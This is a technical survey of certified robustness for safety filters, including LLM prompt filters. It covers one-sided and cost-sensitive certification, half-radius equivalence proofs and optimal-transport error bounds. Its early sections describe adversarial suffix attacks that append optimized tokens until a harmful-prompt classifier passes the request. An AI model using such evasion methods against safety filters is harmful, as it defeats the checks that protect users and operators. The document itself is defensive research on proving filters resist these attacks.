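# One-sided and cost-sensitive robustness certification for safety filters

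## Safety filters, attacks on them, and what a certificate guarantees

A safety filter is a classifier that sorts inputs into harmful and benign before they reach the system behind it. Spam filters and malware scanners have done this for decades, and newer filters screen the prompts that people send to chatbots. An attacker can try to get a harmful input through by altering it until the filter classifies it as benign. One-sided robustness certification proves that no alteration within a stated set will work. It doesn't cover false alarms, where a small change makes the filter classify a benign input as harmful. Cost-sensitive certification generalises the idea by giving each kind of misclassification its own weight in a table called the cost matrix. Both methods exist because making a filter robust to alterations tends to make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and a filter that has to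 be robust in only one direction might lose less accuracy.

### A score, a threshold and two errors

Most filters compute a harmfulness score $g(x)$ for an input $x$ and flag the input if the score exceeds an alarm threshold $t$. Otherwise the input passes. A harmful input that passes is a miss, and a benign input that the filter flags is a false alarm. Lowering $t$ reduces misses and adds false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open-weights prompt filter, treats both as failures, because a filter that blocks too many benign prompts may be too restrictive to use and one that lets harmful requests through is not an effective safety layer.

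Two rates measure how a filter performs on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Clean accuracy is the share of these inputs, both harmful and benign, that the filter classifies correctly. The benign pass rate is the share of the benign ones that it lets through, which is the rate ordinary users notice.

Neither rate is much help in predicting how a filter will perform under attack. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) built a prompt filter by training DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell harmful requests (a tutorial on committing fraud, say) from harmless ones (the theory of supply and demand). The filter caught all 120 of the harmful prompts they held back for testing. They then ran an attack algorithm that appends a string of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads, and keeps swapping them for others that push the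 verdict towards "safe". Twelve tokens of gibberish were enough to bring the detection rate to zero, even though the harmful request still appeared word for word in front of them.

### Perturbation sets and certificates

Proving anything about such attacks requires a perturbation set $B(x)$, which contains every altered version of $x$ that the defender assumes the attacker can produce. For the prompt filter, $B(x)$ might contain the prompt followed by any suffix of at most 20 tokens. Kumar and colleagues also define larger sets, in which the attacker inserts one block of tokens anywhere in the prompt or scatters single tokens through it. All of these attacks are additive, meaning that they add content and remove nothing. For images, $B(x)$ usually contains every image within a radius $r$ of the original, measured for instance by the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the summed squared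 pixel changes.

These sets are far too big to search exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{89}$ suffixes of length 20. Trying known attacks on a filter therefore shows only that those attacks failed, and better attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound on this evidence.

A certificate is a proof that the filter's verdict on an input stays the same over the whole of $B(x)$. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) distinguishes soundness from completeness. A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input whose verdict an allowed alteration could flip, and complete if it also certifies every input whose verdict is stable. Most practical methods are sound but not complete, so when they fail to certify an input, an attack may or may not exist.

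The certified detection rate is the share of harmful test inputs that the filter flags and provably still flags after any allowed alteration. Inputs for which the proof fails count as missed, so the rate is a lower bound on the share that the filter would still flag under the worst allowed attack.

### How certificates are obtained

The most direct method is to bound the network's output. The perturbation set is treated as a range of values for each input, and the range of each neuron is computed layer by layer to give a lower bound on the final score. If that bound is above $t$, no allowed alteration evades the filter. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, handles each neuron's range separately and so ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*,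 give a small example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie in $[-1, 1]$, and let $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. The sum $y_1 + y_2$ equals $2x_1$, so it lies in $[-2, 2]$, but the interval method returns $[-4, 4]$. Suppose a filter's score is this sum plus 3, with a threshold of 0. The true minimum is 1, so the input is safe from attack, but the interval bound is $-1$ and the certificate fails. Tighter methods such as CROWN carry linear functions of the original input through the network and give the exact bounds in this example. Complete verifiers also split the problem into cases until they find a proof or a counterexample. This problem is NP-complete for networks made of ReLU units (the common kind, which output zero for any negative input), and GPU memory limits even the methods that need less computation. α,β-CROWN, which combines these techniques, came first in the 2026 edition of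 the field's annual competition, where the benchmarks included a malware set and a text-safety set. The organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy with the unmodified network, and takes the majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies is classified as harmful, then the majority verdict stays harmful for every alteration of $\ell_2$ size below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In the proof, the classifier that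 loses votes fastest as the input moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After a move of length $d$, its vote share is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which falls to one half exactly at the stated radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, that radius is about 1.16. The method works on any classifier, including one that the defender can only query. But the vote share is estimated from samples, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty, and each input typically requires 2,000 runs of the model. The noise also reduces accuracy. In the paper's experiments on the ImageNet photo collection, clean accuracy was 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

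The remaining method is to build a network with a known limit on its sensitivity. If the score can change by at most $L$, the Lipschitz constant, for each unit of change in the input, then a flagged input stays flagged within a radius of $(g(x) - t)/L$. A single run of the network gives both the score and the certificate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how designers keep $L$ small. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so layers with constant 1 make a network with constant at most 1. In an ordinary trained network, this product is usually so large that the certified radius is almost zero. Constraining the layers has tended to reduce clean accuracy and, for a long time, limited the size of the network, although *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to models with billions of parameters. Some designs of this kind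 are one-sided. For example, adding content to a file can never lower a monotone detector's harmfulness score, so an attack that only adds content cannot get a flagged file past the detector.

### Protecting one direction or both

Symmetric certification seeks certificates for harmful and benign inputs alike. Writing $f(x)$ for the verdict, flag or pass, it asks of every test input $x$, from either class, that

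$$\forall x' \in B(x):\; f(x') = f(x).$$

One-sided certification asks for less. For every harmful test input $x$ that the filter flags, it seeks a proof that

$$\forall x' \in B(x):\; g(x') > t,$$

which amounts to showing that the lowest score anywhere in $B(x)$ is still above the threshold. A benign input has to score at or below $t$ only at the single point $x$. Its neighbours may land on either side.

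Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, treat one-sided certification as a problem in its own right, in which only one "sensitive" class needs certificates. They argue that spammers want spam to pass as ordinary mail, never the reverse, and that the same pattern holds for malware, hate speech and insurance fraud. *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) adopts this setting and gives the example of a car's camera, where an attacker may want the classifier to miss a pedestrian who is there, "but not the other way around". Kumar and colleagues likewise decline to certify safe prompts, reasoning that users have little reason to get their own harmless requests rejected. This assumption about motives has exceptions, as *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes attacks designed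 to make a filter reject benign requests.

### The filter that flags everything

Setting the threshold $t$ below every score the filter can produce makes one-sided certification trivial. Then $g(x') > t$ holds for every harmful $x$ and every $x'$, whatever the perturbation set. The certified detection rate is 100% and the certified radius is infinite, but the benign pass rate is zero.

Pfrommer and colleagues build this into their definition of the problem. As the threshold shifts towards the sensitive class, their classifier approaches a constant one, with infinite certified radii for that class and no accuracy on the other. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out more generally that a classifier that returns the same class everywhere can certify every input while providing no useful information. Symmetric certification exposes this problem because its usual summary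 figure, certified robust accuracy, counts only inputs that are both correctly classified and stable, and a classifier that always predicts the sensitive class gets every benign input wrong. A certified detection rate does not expose it, because the rate is calculated without benign inputs.

Clean accuracy is not a reliable substitute because it depends on the proportion of harmful examples in the test set. A filter that flags everything scores 99% on a test set with 10,000 harmful examples and 100 benign ones.

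A detector can catch nearly all attacks while also refusing most clean inputs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, study a related guarantee, in which a detector added to an ordinary classifier refuses any altered input that would change the classifier's answer. The design accepts false alarms in order to catch attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one of their detectors caught at least 99% of the attacks within a radius of 0.5 but refused 93.6% of the clean images. Training the underlying classifier on attacked images cut the refusals to 32.2%, an improvement that the detection rate alone would not have shown.

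A certified detection rate is meaningful only alongside the benign pass rate. Kumar and colleagues report that, with suffixes of up to 20 tokens in the perturbation set, a version of their filter that prompts the language model Llama 2 certifiably detects 92% of harmful prompts and lets 97% of safe ones through. Showing that one filter does better than another requires comparing their benign pass rates at the same certified detection rate and for the same perturbation set. Papers do not always include this comparison. Pfrommer and colleagues, for instance, mostly compare filters at the threshold where clean accuracy is equal on the two classes, because evaluating every threshold would take too much computation for conventional methods.

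### When the proof happens

Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard use of a certificate as a check on each input when it arrives, possibly already altered. If the system can certify the input, it uses the prediction; otherwise it abstains. If the attacker adds tokens, the defender needs to know that the verdict would have been the same on the original, so the check must cover every input that can be reached by deleting tokens from the one that arrived. This process burdens every user, though most inputs are clean.

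A defender can compute a certified detection rate before deployment by taking a set of unaltered harmful inputs and counting how many the proof succeeds for. Kumar and colleagues point out that they need no adversarial prompts to do this. Their procedure guarantees that if the underlying filter flags a harmful prompt, the full system flags every allowed alteration of it, so counting detections on the unaltered prompts is sufficient. The deployed filter then processes benign traffic without anyone having to certify each input.

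One of Zargarbashi and colleagues' smoothing set-ups uses 2,000 model runs per image, 50 to classify it and 1,950 to compute the certificate. A one-sided filter could skip the 1,950 in daily use, at some risk of getting a close vote wrong with so few samples. It would still need the other 50 for every input, including benign ones, because the procedure that makes a filter robust has to run each time.

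Because the rate is measured in advance, it also describes a particular test collection. The harmful prompts behind the 92% are single requests of 8 to 33 tokens. The proof doesn't cover how well the figure carries over to long documents or many-turn conversations, so that has to be tested.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A prompt that passes the certified filter may still be harmful. Passing the filter shows only that the prompt has no certificate and is not an allowed alteration of a prompt that has one.

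The most obvious gap is harmful input that the filter doesn't recognise. A certificate applies only to harmful prompts that the filter flags correctly. The Llama 2 filter misses 8% of the test prompts, roughly 40 out of 520, and an attacker who starts from one of them may not need to alter anything. Kumar and colleagues say that their method is ineffective in these cases.

The perturbation set also may not resemble what attackers do. A guarantee for 20-token suffixes does not cover a 21-token suffix or a paraphrase, which changes the request itself. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work. For images, Cullen and colleagues note that the usual distance-based sets are unlikely to cover a simple rotation. The problem may be worse for text because it has no obvious notion of a small change that preserves meaning.

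Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, try to get around this by working with a filter's internal representations instead of text. They run thousands of toxic examples through the filter, record the representation that its last layer uses to compute the score, and draw boxes around the resulting points. They then check whether the score stays above the threshold throughout each box. The last layer is simple enough that they can compute the lowest-scoring corner exactly. They tested three filters, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and in every configuration some part of the boxed region scored as benign. I would not read this as a set of working attacks, because a box can contain points that no actual prompt produces, and the method cannot turn a failing point back into text. The results do show that a filter can fail certification on a region that looks like a sensible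 definition of "everything near the known harmful examples".

Cullen and colleagues object more generally that a certificate does not reveal whether the input has already been attacked. An altered input that has fooled the classifier can be certified in its new, wrong class. Brau and colleagues likewise point out that a certified prediction is stable but can still be wrong. One-sided certification avoids the most dangerous form of this problem because it never certifies the verdict "benign", so a successful attack cannot come with a certificate of harmlessness. A milder form remains, since a benign input that the filter wrongly flags may be flagged just as robustly as a harmful one.

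### Other uses of the word "asymmetric"

Pfrommer and colleagues call the one-sided problem asymmetric certified robustness, a name that can be confused with two unrelated ideas. The first is in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022), where asymmetry means that an image may tolerate a large change along one direction in the input space and only a small one along another. Their method, Amoeba, describes the safe region around the image more precisely than a region that extends equally in all directions would.

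*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) uses "asymmetric" to describe noise. Its method adds more noise to some pixels than to others, whereas ordinary randomized smoothing adds the same amount to every pixel. The uneven noise stretches the certified region along the noisier dimensions. Both methods protect whichever class the model predicts, so either would certify a spam filter's "not spam" verdicts in the same way as its "spam" verdicts.

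## What can be proved about the saving from protecting one direction

How much accuracy one-sided certification saves over symmetric certification depends partly on the model and training method, and partly on geometry that applies to every filter. We can isolate the geometric part by assuming an ideal filter, one that can flag any set of inputs, however intricate the boundary, and whose verdicts can be proved stable whenever they are stable.

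An ideal filter is then the set $F$ of inputs that it flags. Let $B_r(x)$ contain every input within distance $r$ of $x$. The filter certifies a harmful input $x$ if all of $B_r(x)$ lies inside $F$, and it passes a benign input $x$ if $x$ lies outside $F$. Symmetric certification also reports the certified benign pass rate, which counts a benign input $x$ only if all of $B_r(x)$ lies outside $F$.

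### Half the radius

One-sided certification at radius $r$ is exactly as hard as symmetric certification at radius $r/2$. A one-sided filter has two error rates, the share of harmful inputs it fails to certify at $r$ and the share of benign inputs it flags. For any such filter, some symmetric filter does at least as well on both at $r/2$, even though it must also certify benign inputs. The reverse also holds. The proof assumes that any two inputs at most $r$ apart have a midpoint, meaning an input within $r/2$ of both. Images with real-valued pixels satisfy this under all the usual norms.

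Start with a one-sided filter that flags the set $F$. Build a new filter that flags an input only if $F$ contains everything within $r/2$ of it:

$$S = \{x : B_{r/2}(x) \subseteq F\}.$$

Suppose the old filter certifies a harmful input $x$ at radius $r$, and an attacker moves it by up to $r/2$, to $x'$. Every point within $r/2$ of $x'$ is within $r$ of $x$ and so lies in $F$, which means the new filter flags $x'$. If $x$ is instead a benign input that the old filter passes, and it is moved by up to $r/2$ to $x'$, then $x$ is a point within $r/2$ of $x'$ that lies outside $F$, so the new filter passes $x'$. The new filter therefore has a certificate at $r/2$ for every harmful input that the old filter certified at $r$, and for every benign input that the old filter passed, even without a certificate.

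For the other direction, start with a symmetric filter that flags the set $S$, with certificates at $r/2$. The new filter flags an input if $S$ contains anything within $r/2$ of it:

$$F = \{x : B_{r/2}(x) \cap S \neq \emptyset\}.$$

Let $x$ be a harmful input with a certificate, and let $x'$ be any alteration of $x$ of size at most $r$. Their midpoint is within $r/2$ of $x$, so it lies in $S$. It is also within $r/2$ of $x'$, so the new filter flags $x'$. Therefore $x$ has a certificate at radius $r$. A benign input with a certificate at $r/2$ has no point of $S$ within that distance, so the new filter passes it.

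The same argument also works for uneven splits. For any $a + b = r$, one-sided certification at $r$ is as hard as protecting harmful inputs at radius $a$ and benign ones at radius $b$, provided intermediate points exist at those distances. Uneven splits are useful for text, where distance usually counts whole edited words or tokens, so an odd radius cannot be divided equally. For example, protecting harmful prompts against three edits is as hard as protecting them against two and benign prompts against one.

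The argument also assumes that distance is the same in both directions, which is false for an attacker who can only add content. If the attacker can add unlimited content, they can turn any two files into the same larger file. No filter can then certify both a harmful file and a benign one, though one-sided certificates are still possible.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, used the same kind of construction for a different problem. In that paper, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input as suspicious. It succeeds if it classifies the clean input correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version. Tramèr proved that a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ can be converted into a classifier that cannot reject inputs and is robust at $\epsilon/2$, and that the reverse conversion is also possible.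 Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

Tramèr stresses that the constructions are computationally inefficient. To classify a single input, the new model has to search a whole ball around it, which is intractable for a neural network. The same is true of the two filters above, so having a symmetric filter at radius 0.5 is not enough to get a usable one-sided filter at radius 1. *Strategic Classification*, a 2015 paper on people who alter their own data to get a favourable decision, also finds a computational obstacle. It gives efficient, nearly optimal learning methods under some assumptions about how difficult the alterations are, but proves that the general problem is NP-hard, even to approximate.

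An approximation that takes less computation would run a symmetric filter and pass an input only if the verdict is "benign" and comes with a certificate at $r/2$. This is the one-sided counterpart of Tramèr's observation that a classifier that abstains whenever it cannot certify its verdict is already a detector. Incomplete proofs do not weaken the guarantee, because an altered version of a certified harmful input always has a flagged point within $r/2$, so no sound method can certify it as benign. However, the filter raises a false alarm whenever the proof fails for a benign input, and it must attempt a proof for every input it would otherwise pass. Filters that raise an alarm if any variant on a list looks harmful don't need a proof, because the list is short enough to check in full.

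The equivalence is useful for checking claims even though it is impractical. Tramèr applied the detector result to 14 published defences and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known, which is a reason to doubt the original results. Certified defences looked much more consistent with the equivalence. One certified detector for CIFAR-10 had a provable error within 3% of that implied by the best certified classifier. By the same logic, a fair comparison for a one-sided filter at radius $r$ is the best symmetric filter at $r/2$. Comparing it with a symmetric filter at $r$ overstates the merit of its method.

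Signal processing has a result similar to the half-radius result. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, study a defender who must decide which of two random sources produced a long sequence of symbols. The attacker alters sequences from only one source, up to a limit on the average distortion per symbol. The two sources remain distinguishable until that limit reaches the earth mover distance between them, which is the smallest average change that turns one source's distribution into the other's. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, let the attacker alter sequences from both sources, with a separate limit for each. If the distortion measure is a true distance, distinguishability depends only on the sum of the limits, so altering one source by up to $r$ makes the same pairs of sources indistinguishable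 as altering both by up to $r/2$.

That theorem concerns very long sequences and a defender who looks only at symbol frequencies. It determines whether both error rates can shrink exponentially as the sequence grows, but it does not give error rates for a single short input. Its condition on the distortion measure also matters. Squared error, for example, is not a true distance, because halving a step's length quarters its squared error. Two attackers with half the squared-error budget each can therefore close a wider gap than one attacker with all of it.

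### The same detection rate with and without benign certificates

A defender who has already chosen a radius asks instead how many more benign inputs get through, at the same certified detection rate, when benign inputs no longer need certificates.

Let $H$ be the set of harmful inputs that the filter has to certify. Certifying an input in $H$ means flagging everything within $r$ of it, so the filter must flag at least

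$$F_H = \bigcup_{x \in H} B_r(x).$$

Flagging inputs outside $F_H$ does not help $H$. It can only add false alarms and bring the flagged region within reach of benign inputs that would otherwise have had certificates. The filter that flags exactly $F_H$ therefore maximizes both the benign pass rate and the certified benign pass rate. A defender would build this filter whether or not they wanted benign certificates, so dropping the benign guarantee does not raise the benign pass rate for this $H$.

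Any gain has to come from elsewhere, such as a different choice of $H$. Under one-sided certification, certifying a harmful input forces the filter to flag the benign inputs within $r$ of it. Symmetric certification also prevents benign inputs up to $2r$ away from being certified. The best harmful inputs to certify can therefore differ between the two, even at the same certified detection rate. A defender may also choose a different operating point, with more false alarms and more certified detections, or fewer of both.

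The remaining gains arise because real filters fall short of the ideal. A network of limited size may be unable to trace the edge of $F_H$, and training it to give stable verdicts around benign inputs as well may pull the boundary away from where it should be. Loose bounds also contribute. With interval bounds, for instance, a network usually has to be trained to make the bounds tight, and requiring tight bounds around both classes constrains it more than requiring them around one. These gains cannot be calculated from the geometry, so only experiments can measure them.

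### A worked example

Suppose each input to a filter is a single number. Harmful inputs are normally distributed with mean $+2$ and benign inputs with mean $-2$, both with standard deviation 1. The attacker can shift an input by up to 1. The filter flags every input above a threshold $t$.

A harmful input has a certificate if it is still above $t$ after a downward shift of 1. This happens with probability $\Phi(1 - t)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A benign input passes with probability $\Phi(2 + t)$, and it passes with a certificate with probability $\Phi(1 + t)$. Two thresholds give these rates:

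| Threshold | Certified detection rate | Benign pass rate | Certified benign pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| −0.5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 69.1% |

If both classes need certificates and count equally, the best threshold is 0, where each class has an error rate of 15.9%. If only harmful inputs need certificates, the attack in effect moves the harmful mean from $+2$ to $+1$ and leaves the benign mean at $-2$. The best threshold is then $-0.5$, halfway between these means. Moving the threshold from 0 to $-0.5$ lowers the average of the two error rates from 9.1% to 6.7%.

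The second row follows from the half-radius result. With a shift of 0.5 and a threshold of 0, a symmetric filter certifies $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93.3%, of each class. Flagging everything within 0.5 of the symmetric filter's flagged region lowers the threshold to $-0.5$ and gives the one-sided filter, which has the same two rates at twice the shift.

The table also agrees with the matched comparison. At a certified detection rate of 84.1%, the threshold has to be 0, and the benign pass rate is 97.7% whether or not the defender also wants benign certificates. Moving the threshold to $-0.5$ raises certified detection by 9.2 percentage points and lowers the benign pass rate by 4.4 points, which may be a good trade. The matched comparison keeps both the radius and the detection rate fixed, while the other result compares guarantees at different radii.

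A more complex filter would not help in this example. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved that for any classifier of two normal distributions of this kind, there is a linear classifier that does at least as well both on clean inputs and under attack. Their proof handles each class separately, so it also covers the one-sided case, where robustness is certified for harmful inputs and benign inputs are clean.

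Dobriban and colleagues' main finding is about class imbalance, which is normal for a safety filter because most traffic is benign. When both classes are equally common, the threshold that minimises ordinary error also minimises error under attack. When one class is rarer, the two thresholds differ, and no amount of data, computation or model complexity removes the difference.

Suppose that only 1% of the inputs in the example are harmful and that all errors count equally. The formula of Dobriban and colleagues gives a best threshold of 1.15 for clean inputs and 2.30 for symmetric robustness. At the higher threshold, the certified detection rate is only 9.7%. The threshold moves so far toward the harmful inputs because they are rare, so a tiny improvement in the certification of benign inputs outweighs a large loss in detection. If only the harmful class is under attack, the best threshold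 is 1.03, with a certified detection rate of 48.7%. This filter passes 99.88% of benign inputs, compared with 99.999% for the symmetric filter.

The gap between 9.7% and 48.7% comes entirely from where the threshold is set, so it is not a strong argument for one-sided certification. The owner of the symmetric filter could get exactly the one-sided result by lowering the threshold to 1.03, without any new training or proof.

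### When the better filter uses different evidence

With one feature, a one-sided filter can differ from a symmetric filter only in its threshold, but with several features it can also give weight to evidence that the symmetric filter has to ignore. It can then outperform the symmetric filter even at the same detection rate.

In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) solve the symmetric problem for an attacker who can shift every feature by up to $\beta$. They assume two equally common classes, each normally distributed, with opposite means. If the noise in the features is independent and equally large, any feature whose mean is less than $\beta$ from zero is useless, because the attacker can erase the difference between the class means in that feature.

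A second version of the example adds ten weak features, each with mean $+0.9$ for harmful inputs and $-0.9$ for benign ones, and lets the attacker shift all eleven features by up to 1. If the attacker can shift both classes, it can move the mean of every weak feature to 0 for both. The weak features then carry no information, and the best symmetric filter uses only the strong one. Its certified detection rate is 84.1% and its benign pass rate is 97.7%, as before.

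If only harmful inputs are under attack, their mean on each weak feature falls from 0.9 to $-0.1$, but the benign mean stays at $-0.9$. A gap of 0.8 remains on each weak feature, next to a gap of 3 on the strong one. The distance between the two distributions is now

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 10 \times 0.8^2} \approx 3.92$$

standard deviations, instead of 3. A filter that weights the features in proportion to their gaps and keeps the certified detection rate at 84.1% passes $\Phi(2.92)$, or 99.8%, of benign inputs. False alarms drop from 2.3% to 0.2%. In exchange, only 54.8% of benign inputs would have certificates, down from 84.1%.

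Both filters certify the same share of harmful inputs, but not exactly the same inputs, so the result for a fixed $H$ still holds. How much a real filter could gain this way depends on how much of its evidence would survive an attack on one class but not attacks on both. In this model, that evidence comes from the features whose means are between $r/2$ and $r$ away from zero.

### How much error is unavoidable

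The same questions can be answered for any data, including real data, which rarely follow normal distributions. Bhagoji and colleagues start with pairs of inputs, one from each class. If an attacker can turn both into the same altered input, no classifier can get both right under attack. An attacker who can move each input a distance of up to $\beta$ can do this when the two inputs are at most $2\beta$ apart.

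In the one-sided problem, only the harmful input moves, so a harmful and a benign input conflict when they are at most $r$ apart. For a finite test set, the minimum number of errors equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be chosen so that no input appears in two of them. Each chosen pair forces at least one error, either a harmful input without a certificate or a benign input that the filter flags. The König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory guarantees that excluding this same number of inputs is enough to remove every conflict. An ideal filter can then achieve the minimum by flagging everything within $r$ of the remaining harmful inputs, which flags none of the remaining benign ones. Bhagoji and colleagues cite the same theorem for the symmetric case, where inputs conflict when they are at most $2\beta$ apart.

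For general distributions, the counterpart of picking lines is optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Let $D$ be the smallest share of the harmful distribution that has to travel further than $r$ to become the benign distribution. A theorem of Strassen, which Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, use and extend, can be written in the notation of filters as

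$$\sup_H \big[P_{\text{harmful}}(H) - P_{\text{benign}}(F_H)\big] = D.$$

The first term is the certified detection rate and the second is the false-alarm rate, so the lowest possible average error of a one-sided filter is $(1 - D)/2$ when both classes are weighted equally. Pydi and Jog study the symmetric problem, where the same expression gives the lowest error at radius $r/2$. This is another way to derive the half-radius result. In the example with one feature, $D$ is 0.866 and the error is 6.7%, which matches the table. Pydi and Jog also extend the theory to classes of unequal size, which is needed for a filter whose traffic is mostly benign.

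Other work extends such limits to more problems. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) derives the exact optimal classifier for several distributions on a line. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, computes optimal attacks by matching pairs, including for attack models not based on distance. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the bounds to more than two classes and to other loss functions, which brings them closer to the cost-matrix setting.

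Bhagoji and colleagues tested how close trained models come to the limit, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They computed the limit by measuring all distances between the two classes and finding the best possible matching, then compared it with the error of networks trained on attacked images. The networks made more errors than the limit required, and the gap widened as the attacker's radius grew. The gap was clearest on CIFAR-10 with a cap on the change to each pixel. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the unavoidable error in their sample was zero up to a radius of 0.2, while the defences of the time had worked only up to 0.1.

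By the half-radius argument, an ideal one-sided filter could separate the same images without error up to a radius of 0.4. So conflicts between the classes explain little of the accuracy that robust models lose on photographs like these. Most of the loss must come from the models, the training and the bounds, and one-sided training could plausibly recover some of it.

A sample of 4,000 images understates the true limit because it misses conflicts with images that nobody sampled. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) attributes part of the shortfall of certified models to overlap between classes, which limits certified accuracy under any training method. Such limits can be hard to estimate. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a three-class example in which the lowest possible error is 1/3 for every distribution in a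 sequence but 2/3 for the limiting distribution, where the third class comes within the attacker's reach. A small error in measuring distances could similarly change an estimate for a real filter if many inputs lie at the edge of the perturbation set.

### Benign inputs within reach of harmful ones

A benign input that lies inside the perturbation set of a certified harmful input is a guaranteed false alarm, because the filter has to flag everything in that set and cannot distinguish an attacker's input from an identical one sent by an innocent user. Better models, tighter bounds and one-sided training do not change this. The defender has to either accept the false alarm or give up the certificate.

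For text, a single edit can produce such conflicts. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that differ from them as little as possible. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request for a script that can "exploit" software vulnerabilities, and the harmless one replaces "exploit" with "identify". In another, the harmful prompt is about teaching children to use firearms, and the harmless one is about teaching them to use computers. If the perturbation set allows the attacker to replace one word, a filter that certifies the harmful prompt in each pair must also flag the harmless one.

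On a test set made up only of such pairs, each pair can contribute a certified detection or a benign pass but not both, so the certified detection rate and the benign pass rate add up to at most 100%. A filter that flags everything already reaches that total.

Filters without certificates do much better on prompts of this sort. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe contrasts made by slightly editing the safe prompts. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its filter, Arbiter, wrongly flags only 4.8% of the safe prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* is trained directly for this ability with 155,769 benign "twins" of harmful prompts, which keep the topic and the alarming vocabulary but change the intent. This training teaches a filter to reverse its verdict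 over small changes in wording, which a certificate against word substitutions rules out.

The conflict comes from the perturbation set. A set defined by the number of edits doesn't distinguish edits that disguise a request from edits that turn it into a different one, such as replacing "identify" with "exploit".

Perturbation sets that only allow additions avoid most of these collisions, but not all. Suppose a filter certifies the prompt "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" as harmful against any suffix of up to 20 tokens. It must then also flag "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb disposal robot", because "disposal robot" is a suffix of fewer than 20 tokens. A defender could exclude such endings from the perturbation set, but then the certificate would not cover attacks that use them.

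## Image experiments that compare cost-sensitive and symmetric training

Image classifiers provide the most direct evidence of how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained to protect benign inputs as well as harmful ones. A few studies trained the same kind of network twice, once with equal protection for every class and once with extra protection where errors matter most. Most of these networks sort images into ten classes, so their results don't apply directly to a filter with two.

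### A cost for each misclassification

A cost matrix $C$ has a row for each true class and a column for each verdict. The entry $C_{jk}$ is the harm done if an attacker alters an input of class $j$ so that the model assigns it to class $k$, with zero for errors that do not matter. Consider an image filter with two harmful categories, weapons and violence, and one benign class. If the only harm comes from harmful images that pass, the matrix is

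$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with the classes in that order. Confusing the two harmful categories costs nothing, and neither does a false alarm. Symmetric certification puts a 1 everywhere off the diagonal.

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) used such matrices to train certified networks. For each class $j$, the paper defines $\Omega_j$ as the set of target classes $k$ with $C_{jk} > 0$. In the example, this set contains only "benign" for each harmful category and is empty for the benign class. An input of class $j$ has a cost-sensitive certificate if a proof shows that class $j$ scores higher than every class in $\Omega_j$ under every allowed alteration.

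The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of inputs without such a certificate, counting only inputs from classes with a non-empty $\Omega_j$. In a two-class filter with a cost only on misses, it equals 100% minus the certified detection rate. When costs differ, Zhang and Evans report the robust cost, which adds up the costs of all the changes that the proof fails to rule out:

$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \sum_{k \in \Omega_{y_i}} C_{y_i k} \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{no proof that } x_i \text{ is safe from becoming } k].$$

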